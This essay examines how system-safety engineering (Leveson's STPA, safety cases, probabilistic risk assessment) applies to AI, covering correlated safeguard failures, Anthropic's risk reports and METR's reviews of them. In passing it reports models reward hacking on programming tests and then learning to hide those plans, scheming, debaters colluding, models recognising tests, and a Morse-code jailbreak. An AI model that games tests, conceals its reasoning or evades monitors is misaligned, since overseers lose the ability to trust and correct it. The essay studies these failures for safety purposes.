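Even a partial overlap in what two safeguards miss weakens the protection more than one might expect. Suppose a chatbot company has a filter that checks replies before users see them and a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards, and each misses 1 harmful request in 100. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the filter misses 100. If the misses are independent, the monitor will catch all but one of those on average.

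Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have a common cause, perhaps because both fail on requests in a certain dialect. Both will miss the same 50 requests, and the monitor will catch nearly all the others that the filter misses. About 50 of the 10,000 requests (1 in 200) will get past both safeguards, although the company expected only one request to do so.

| Share of each safeguard's misses that have a common cause | Harmful requests that get past both |
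|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third safeguard that also fails on the dialect would barely help, because the same 50 requests would get past it. The company would do better to replace the monitor with one that misses 1 request in 20 but shares no blind spots with the filter. Although the new monitor would miss five times as many requests on its own, only about 5 of the 10,000 would get past both safeguards, a tenth as many as before. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research, arguing that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others is often worth more than a stronger one that fails when they do.

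### Why safeguards fail together

Leveson expects safeguards to have common causes of failure because the people who design, fund and run one are usually involved in the others. Her example is an offshore oil platform whose risk analysis treated failures of the foundation, the supporting frame and the deck as separate ways for an accident to start. If a tight budget led the builders to use poor materials in one, they probably did so in all three, and a single large wave could break them together.

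She uses the *Titanic* to illustrate how a common cause can be a belief. The ship was going too fast, nobody kept a proper watch for icebergs, there were too few lifeboats, and the crew had held no lifeboat drills. People who think a ship is unsinkable have less reason to worry about any of these seemingly unrelated problems. Similarly, an AI company that believed its model was harmless might test its filter less and hire fewer people to read the monitor's alerts.

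In AI, the safeguards may be copies or close relatives of the system they guard against, a common cause of failure that oil platforms don't have. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If similar models do all three jobs, the builder may introduce a flaw that both the defender and the tester miss. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If that trend continues, a company could upgrade both its agent and its monitor and end up with less independent protection.

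Dung and Mai examined whether seven proposed ways of making models safe, mostly by training them differently, could fail for the same reasons. For each method, they asked which of seven conditions could make it fail. The cheapest methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. For instance, they could all fail if a model learnt early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model applied its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way.

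Dung and Mai were more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to qualities such as honesty, and adjust them. This doesn't depend on debaters or judges, though a deceptive model might evade it. Dung and Mai write that the pair would prevent almost all the failures on their list. But by their own analysis, both methods are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, which is probably the most worrying of those failures.

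Dung and Mai say that these are judgements rather than measurements. Two methods can also share a weakness without always failing at once. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls around a model, so their results don't show that the slices in the *Second Key Update* diagram would fail together. A filter built on different principles from the model, and run by a team with its own budget, could add a good deal of protection. Leveson objects to multiplying the failure rates, which the diagram doesn't do, but the diagram also doesn't show how much safety the layers add.

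### Putting a number on the risk

In traditional probabilistic risk assessment, analysts trace the routes from a danger to a loss, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version for AI that would cover many dangers at once and express them consistently. The obstacles it names include AI systems' ability to adapt to new contexts, the difficulty of seeing how they work, and harms that spread through society instead of coming from a technical failure.

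Leveson argues that the problem starts with the calculation's inputs. Analysts use failure rates, but a design error doesn't have one. The indicator lights on the Air Force's relief valve were always wired wrongly, and nobody could have put a probability on that. If the analysts had noticed the wiring, she says, they should have changed it. An indicator with the same kind of flaw misled operators at Three Mile Island. It showed that someone had ordered a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

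Past failure rates are little help if the new system differs from the old one. Leveson warns that a new design feature, or putting a computer in control, can make those rates highly questionable. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developer discovers only after release. Analysts also have no good way to calculate the effect of poor management or a weak safety culture, so they leave it out or make up a number.

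MIRI's essay was written from within the tradition she criticises. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, where engineers placed each danger on a grid called a risk matrix. One axis shows how likely the event is in a year, to the nearest power of ten, and the other shows how bad it would be. The company then compares each square with the risk it will tolerate. Most well-run American oil companies would treat the worst squares as unacceptable, and might shut a whole plant if they couldn't reduce a risk that fell in one.

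The engineer admits that the method mostly fails for AI that is smarter than people. AI companies have benchmarks instead of the years of records and detailed accident models that refineries have. The essay still puts AI on the matrix, using a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

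By the engineer's very rough estimate, an international ban on superintelligence would make extinction ten to a hundred times less likely, and a huge investment in alignment research would make it another ten times less likely. Together, they would reduce a 5% risk to 50 in a million at best, still about 17 times Compton's limit. The essay concedes that the 5–10% figure covers the whole field of AI, rather than one project in one year, and ignores AI's benefits.

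Compton had no record of past nuclear explosions to draw on, but physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate what would happen. AI researchers have neither the record nor the theory, so the AI figure comes from a survey of what experts believe. Those beliefs may be a reason for alarm, but they can't substitute for a calculation like the physicists'.

Still, a company that releases a model has judged the remaining risk small enough to accept, even if it refuses to state a probability. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of this risk, and asks companies to state what they are accepting and why. This is a fair demand, because even a rough figure would show whether a company thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and outsiders can challenge a number more easily than an assurance.

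Some decisions don't require a probability estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because the companies' tests couldn't rule out that the models could help someone make biological weapons. A rule based on such tests can determine when to add safeguards, but not how many are enough. To decide that, a company needs at least a rough idea of how effective each safeguard is, which STPA doesn't provide.

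Refinery engineers also distinguish evident failures, which people notice during ordinary work, from hidden ones, and this distinction may be more useful than the matrix. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Failures in emergency safeguards tend to be hidden because nobody relies on the safeguards from day to day.

The engineer worries that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If they train a cheating model until tests no longer detect the cheating, they may have taught it to cheat more discreetly. Tegmark and colleagues describe a model that openly wrote "let's hack" while finding ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learnt to disguise them.

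This affects any probability based on tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But if some of the improvement came from better concealment, the residual risk would be higher than 1%, and you couldn't tell from the test results alone by how much.

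### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and its offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha platform disaster. In 2024, papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, largely on the grounds that other dangerous industries used them. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them the same year.

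Researchers have sketched an "inability argument", which holds that a model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the skill. The evidence is that testers tried to get the model to show that skill and failed. Such evidence can be weak, and Tegmark and colleagues say current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability. They mention a system that would explain how to build a bomb if asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after the system's release.

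Feakins and colleagues report that by March 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but that the research behind them had drifted away from safety engineering practice. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. Most of the AI research addresses only whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

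An engineer can choose the shape of an aircraft's wing and calculate its strength, but a developer can't yet choose a model's inclinations so directly, so an AI safety case will probably have to rely more heavily on tests. Neglecting the developer's own organisation is harder to excuse. Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about company culture matter only for less capable systems. More depends on the people in charge of a model when it is more capable and less well understood.

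Their corrections wouldn't turn these documents into Leveson's kind of safety work. They define a hazard as any potential source of harm, and risk as probability combined with severity. They also rely on a British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They offer this rule for handling existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite, but it doesn't work very well there because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

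Leveson objects to safety cases altogether. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that someone can always find an argument that a system is safe, even if it is dangerous. People who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read doubtful evidence in its favour. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work.

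Her main example is a British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. She says the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, calling the Nimrod's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and saying it had missed the key dangers. But he was describing one bad safety case, which can't show that a good one is impossible, and he wanted people to use safety cases to manage risk instead of assuming safety.

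Leveson made the criticism at greater length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated Britain's offshore oil and gas industry for ten years and helped develop its safety case rules, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He disputes her claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, saying he found no source for it. He also points out that detailed rules have the same weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

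He agrees with her about confirmation bias, though, as do Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases and call the danger credible. Wilkinson says a well-qualified regulator must counter it by challenging the company's argument. He cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. In some companies, nobody had thought about the operations so rigorously before. He accepts, however, that it is hard to show how many major disasters safety cases have prevented, because such disasters are rare and have many causes.

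His answer works well for the North Sea but is awkward to apply to AI. If a company writes its own safety case, judges it, and then releases the model, nobody with the power to block the release has challenged the argument. Publishing the safety case would help, but outside critics would still lack that power.

As another remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak reasons to dismiss the idea for AI. Paying capable people to argue against the safety case is an obvious way to try to counter confirmation bias, as long as they have the same access to the model as the people defending it.

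### Can hazard analysis feed a safety case?

The two approaches might also be combined. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani include the steps of STPA as claims and evidence in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram. GSN is a standard way to diagram a safety case, from a main claim down to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also use GSN and likewise want a risk assessment to underpin the argument. The search for dangers would then come before the attempt to show that the company has dealt with them.

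In a 2020 talk summarised in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), Leveson said that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe was using it wrongly. She wants analysts to produce safety requirements while designers can still act on them, instead of judging a finished design.

The clinic that sorts patients' messages with a language model shows the difference. Suppose its manager wants to argue that a clinician reads every urgent message within an hour. Someone looking for evidence to support that claim would find the model's excellent benchmark score and the nurse's rota, and might stop there. Neither shows that a second message about hay fever tablets can move an urgent conversation out of the nurse's queue.

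If analysts had applied STPA first, the clinic would have changed the software so that only a nurse could move an urgent conversation. The safety case could then cite that requirement and a test in which a patient sends an urgent message followed by a trivial one. If the manager had instead ordered the analysis after signing the contract, and needed it by Friday so the clinic could open the service on Monday, the same diagram would have been much less likely to change anything.

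## Whether research practice changed

A clinic that orders a hazard analysis three days before it opens can truthfully say that it uses STPA. AI researchers and companies can borrow from system safety in the same shallow way, so it helps to separate four degrees of uptake:

| Degree of uptake | At the clinic | What would show it in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the field | The contract mentions the *STPA Handbook* | References to Leveson or other safety theorists |
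| Using its words | The manager calls the nurse "a layer of defence" | Terms such as "hazard" or "sociotechnical", and whether they keep their meaning |
| Carrying out its methods | Someone draws the control structure and asks the four questions about each command | A finished analysis that other people can read |
| Acting on the results | The software now lets only a nurse move an urgent conversation | A changed design, release or research plan, with a record linking the change to the analysis |

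These don't have to come in order. An engineer who has never heard of Leveson may notice the dangerous filing rule and change it. Action is also the hardest to attribute to the analysis, because a company might have made the same change without it.

### What the published research covers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed what AI safety researchers work on. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and then narrowed the results to papers about some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 candidates, of which they kept 383 and sorted them by the risks they addressed:

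| Risk | Papers | Share | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 23.2% | Corrupted or mislabelled data makes a model inaccurate |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% | Nobody can see how a model reaches its answers |
| System misspecification | 66 | 13.9% | Designers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 12.0% | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
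| Unsafe exploration | 54 | 11.4% | An agent does damage while it learns |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | 10.3% | Someone designs an input to fool the model |
| Changing conditions | 47 | 9.9% | The model meets data unlike its training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% | An agent tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers address several risks, and the shares are percentages of that total.

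The work under the heading "lack of control enforcement" is mainly about getting an agent's goals to match people's preferences, although the heading closely resembles Leveson's account of accidents. Only part of this work examines whether a system is safe in the setting where people use it. Just over half of the 383 papers developed and tested algorithms or trained agents in simulation, while seven were classed as real-world testing.

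In their survey, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice. They compare work on keeping agents within constraints to control theory, and work on accurate, robust classifiers to reliability engineering. They didn't count how many papers cite a safety engineer or contain a hazard analysis, so these analogies can't show that AI safety researchers borrowed from the older fields. Leveson would also draw a less flattering conclusion from the comparison with reliability engineering, since she criticizes people for mistaking reliability for safety.

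The search favoured some topics. One of its three search terms for safety was "robust", which probably helps to explain why noise and outliers ranked first. The reviewers also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application. This rule is sensible for a survey of general methods, but it could have excluded the papers that would show system safety in use, because a hazard analysis is nearly always about one application. Most attempts to apply STPA to machine learning also came after the cut-off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

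The survey is more convincing about how little of the peer-reviewed literature concerns human extinction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that only a very small fraction does, and that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy. She wants governments to borrow directly from older industries, for instance by creating a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation.

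Some critics object that present-day fixes won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, as aircraft inspection did by learning from failures. This is a good argument for a near-miss database but a weaker answer to the objection, because these critics worry about a failure that nobody would survive to learn from.

### A separate research culture

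In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offered one reason why researchers on existential risk might overlook older safety fields. They wrote that the community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions", a phrase Kroll and colleagues quote, and did not engage with work outside its disciplines and ideology. At the Stanford workshop, Ahmed had described the community's forums, forecasts and prizes. These could limit borrowing from older fields, because a researcher who gets readers, funding and a job through them may never meet a reviewer trained in accident investigation. According to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, members of the community also work across industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them lasting influence on the wider debate.

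*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts by defining AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work in Leveson's tradition would plainly qualify. But the paper finds that people in the field often speak and act in ways that conflict with this definition, even though many would probably accept it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* partly defends the separation. It grants that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and says this freed them from academia's baggage and perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. It also points out that a university could have afforded the work behind the first GPT model, but OpenAI did it, in 2018. So researchers who wanted to study powerful AI early had some reason not to wait for universities.

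By 2026, at least, AI safety researchers were drawing on outside work, so the charge that they ignore it is too strong. Hendrycks and his co-authors cited Leveson and Perrow, MIRI published a refinery engineer's essay, and Barrett and colleagues worked through STPA's control loop. But most of this consists of citing sources and borrowing vocabulary, and few people outside Hendrycks's circle used the X-Risk Sheet.

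Kroll and colleagues, in turn, explicitly reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when these draw attention from systems already in use. They also cite 2021 work by Hendrycks and others as an example of treating AI as so alien that safety has to be reinvented. That criticism is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's agenda of the same year, which drew on both Leveson and the US Department of Defense.

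### What companies publish

By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks, according to the *Second Key Update*. These frameworks describe what a company plans to do, but Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they studied did not name who was responsible for several important decisions.

Risk reports are more informative about what a company has done. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026 and its second in August. The August report argues in eight numbered claims that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm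 if a model were misaligned.

This part of the report is structured as a safety case. The search for dangers appears in a description of the threat near the start and in Claim 7, which states that this threat modelling is sufficient. Claim 7 takes up about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim about unnoticed misalignment. None of the headings mentions losses, a control structure or unsafe control actions.

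Headings are weak evidence, because a company can analyse hazards without publishing a chapter on the analysis. Anthropic also lists ways its argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But if the threat model omits a route to disaster, detailed evidence about the other routes won't make up for the omission. An analyst using STPA would want to see much more of the work behind Claim 7.

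Another part of the August report is closer in spirit to system safety because it describes things that went wrong inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among them a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which is a hazard in almost exactly Leveson's sense. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in the classifiers Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and a refinery engineer would call it a hidden failure.

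Disclosures like these give outsiders feedback that few industries volunteer, but they don't show that anyone had looked for such gaps systematically. An analyst at the clinic would ask beforehand how the staff would know if the sorting software had stopped working. Somebody at Anthropic may have asked the same about the classifiers, but if so, the answer was wrong for most of a year.

### What the outside reviewers found

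METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed several parts of these reports, and its findings are the best public evidence of what Anthropic's assurance is based on. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training meant to align the models. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

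In Leveson's terms, the reviewers were reassured more by the limited capabilities of the model being controlled than by the controls on it. If the next model is more capable and the safeguards stay the same, the argument for low risk loses its main support, even if no one at the company has done anything wrong.

METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI might speed up research too fast for people to manage, show a similar gap between conclusion and argument. In its February report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from this to be very low, and METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support that judgement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning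 threshold.

The effect of such reviews depends on the reviewers' position. Kroll and colleagues say that without independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions, an official critic may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate did little good when the rest of the team treated the dissent as a formality. Hiring people to argue against safety cases may therefore not be enough to fix them.

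METR's position was mixed by these standards. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had extensive access to unpublished data for its November work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check them.

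The reviewers' influence is harder to judge. Anthropic's August report announces changes to how the company reviews its risk reports and what it redacts, but this doesn't show that METR's criticism in May caused them. Practice did change when METR's access improved between October and November, but that change came through the young profession of AI evaluation, and nothing ties it to Leveson's work.

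### Decisions about releases

AI companies sometimes change a release because of what they find. Bengio and colleagues reported that three companies strengthened safeguards in 2025 when tests couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from Nathan Calvin with a list of costly safety decisions. The summary of that list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes delaying Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking.

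These decisions meet the standard of acting on results, but most of those results concerned what a model could do rather than gaps in the company's own controls.

Calvin had complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right that a rule written for one model will suit the next one badly. But Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, rather than reargue the point each time. An earlier commitment would be most useful when a company is under commercial pressure, because it is then poorly placed to judge a new case for delay.

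On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no evidence that system safety influenced these promises. Banks and food companies also have safety or compliance teams and outside auditors, and "internal controls" is a common accounting term. The standards could still require what Leveson would want, such as a named person who can halt a deployment and an auditor who checks how long halting it takes.

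### Governments and standards bodies

Shalaleh Rismani, who had adapted the hazard analysis method STPA for machine learning, co-wrote the November 2025 *Second Key Update*, part of the most prominent international assessment of AI safety. Her speciality is hard to see in the result. The update's picture of layered safeguards uses Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Kroll and colleagues describe as an older model that safety science has moved beyond. Rismani was one of many authors, and the update was meant to summarise the field, so her involvement shows little more than that the two communities are in contact.

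In 2024, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute used Leveson's control structure as a starting point for modelling loss of control. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework that treats managing AI risk as a matter for whole organisations. Kroll and colleagues think the framework is too flexible to use without a lot of interpretation, and that most of the technical standards now being drafted deal with the behaviour or reliability of single components. NIST has also announced a testbed for studying risks in their social setting.

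This kind of work does receive funding, but much of the funded work consists of frameworks and surveys. Barrett and colleagues wrote their framework in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, and a Schmidt Sciences grant supported Kasirzadeh's part of the literature review. Neither work analyses a real AI company from the inside.

### The case that the lessons remain unlearned

Kroll and colleagues make the fullest argument that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. They draw six lessons from past disasters and say that the industry has learnt none of them:

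- Organisations misjudge risk. A model for allocating healthcare in the United States used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias, but didn't see that their choice of measure concealed it.
- Incentives work against safety. Boeing is the main example. At AI companies, they say, staff get rewards for releases and growth, and safety reviewers can't veto a launch.
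- Permanent rushing uses up safety margins. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.
- People hide bad news. A stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds, and the bank's risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.
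- Safe components don't guarantee a safe system. In 2024 a faulty data update for a widely used security program crashed computers around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets.
- Companies push responsibility down to users and operators. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, the nurse whose job is to check it may get the blame.

The last of these applies to how companies use AI now, because "a human in the loop" is a common safeguard. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who only supervise a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. A nurse who checks hundreds of good recommendations will be badly prepared to catch a bad one, and the company can still say that a professional approved it.

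The historical half of the argument is well supported, since investigators have studied most of these disasters for years. The half about AI companies has less support. It relies partly on interviews, including those by Rismani and colleagues, in which practitioners complained about incentives and lack of authority. These interviews deserve weight, but Kroll and colleagues don't compare AI companies with firms in other industries, or look for companies that learnt a lesson and avoided a disaster. The six lessons are also so broad that an investigator could probably find at least one of them unlearned in almost any large organisation.

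They also overstate what the system-level approach has achieved. They write that it has shown substantial progress in making AI fit for high-stakes uses, and cite Delfos and colleagues among others, but the study by Delfos and colleagues didn't measure whether any system became safer. The literature they draw on also comes from a small group. Dobbe wrote with Raji and with Rismani, and Andrew Smart, one of Kroll's co-authors, also wrote with Rismani.

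They are more cautious about STAMP, Leveson's accident theory, and question whether it will be useful for AI at all, because engineers normally specify what each part of a system should do, while a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples and may have no specification to analyse. They also worry that describing injustice or loss of dignity in terms of losses and hazards could leave out much of what activists and policymakers care about.

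They also worry that a good analysis may mislead people more than a poor one, because a more detailed diagram makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. They offer no remedy and call for research, including studies of how these methods perform inside real organisations. Even that research will face a problem they describe well, which is that a year without accidents doesn't prove that a safety method worked, although an accident does prove that it failed.

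### Why uptake has been slow

Lack of access explains much of what academics haven't done. An outsider can't draw the control structure of a company that won't say who reports to whom, so Carlucci and colleagues had to use a generic developer. METR's redactions show how much a company may still withhold from the public. But some companies do cooperate with outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Secrecy also can't explain why a company's own engineers, who have the organisation chart, would not do the analysis themselves.

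Speed is another common explanation. Google's engineers needed some weeks to analyse one complex system, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model. This is a serious problem for an analysis of how a particular model behaves. It matters less for much of what STPA would examine in an AI company, such as who may pause a deployment and how warnings reach them, because these arrangements don't need to be analysed again every time the company trains a model.

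Kroll and colleagues provide a useful test of this explanation with Site Reliability Engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. These services are complex and change constantly, yet they rarely go down for long. One of the discipline's main tools is the error budget. If a company decides that a service must be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages have used up that time, the team delays launching new features until the service has recovered.

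This is a limit agreed in advance, with a measurement and an action attached, which is difficult to achieve in most AI safety frameworks. Managers can usually override it, but this is deliberately made hard, and they have to account for it afterwards. The discipline is meant to produce reliability and allows a certain number of failures, so Leveson wouldn't call it safety. It does show that fast-moving software companies can hold themselves to limits when they want to.

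Companies have a strong reason to prevent outages, because an outage loses them customers the same day. Harm from an AI model often falls on someone else, such as a family accused of fraud or a patient whose message nobody reads, and a catastrophe would fall on everyone. Google's best-documented use of STPA, for example, was to prevent failures in its own computing services. This difference in incentives would explain why Rismani's interviewees liked the method's structure but doubted that their employers would adopt it.

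Poor fit with AI development may explain the limited uptake of system safety methods, and nobody has ruled it out. STPA needs a defined use, which general-purpose models lack. Practitioners also reasonably asked for proof that it works before investing in it, but the best controlled comparison so far involved 21 students and no machine learning. If poor fit were the main obstacle, however, some companies would probably have tried STPA on their models and abandoned it, and there is little public evidence that any did.

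Incentives therefore seem the most likely main cause, although the evidence is a few dozen interviews and the example of one company. A simpler possibility is that AI companies did want something from safety engineering but got it from safety cases, which give them a document to show regulators and the public when they release a model. An STPA analysis instead produces a list of things to fix, with no guarantee that the list is complete.
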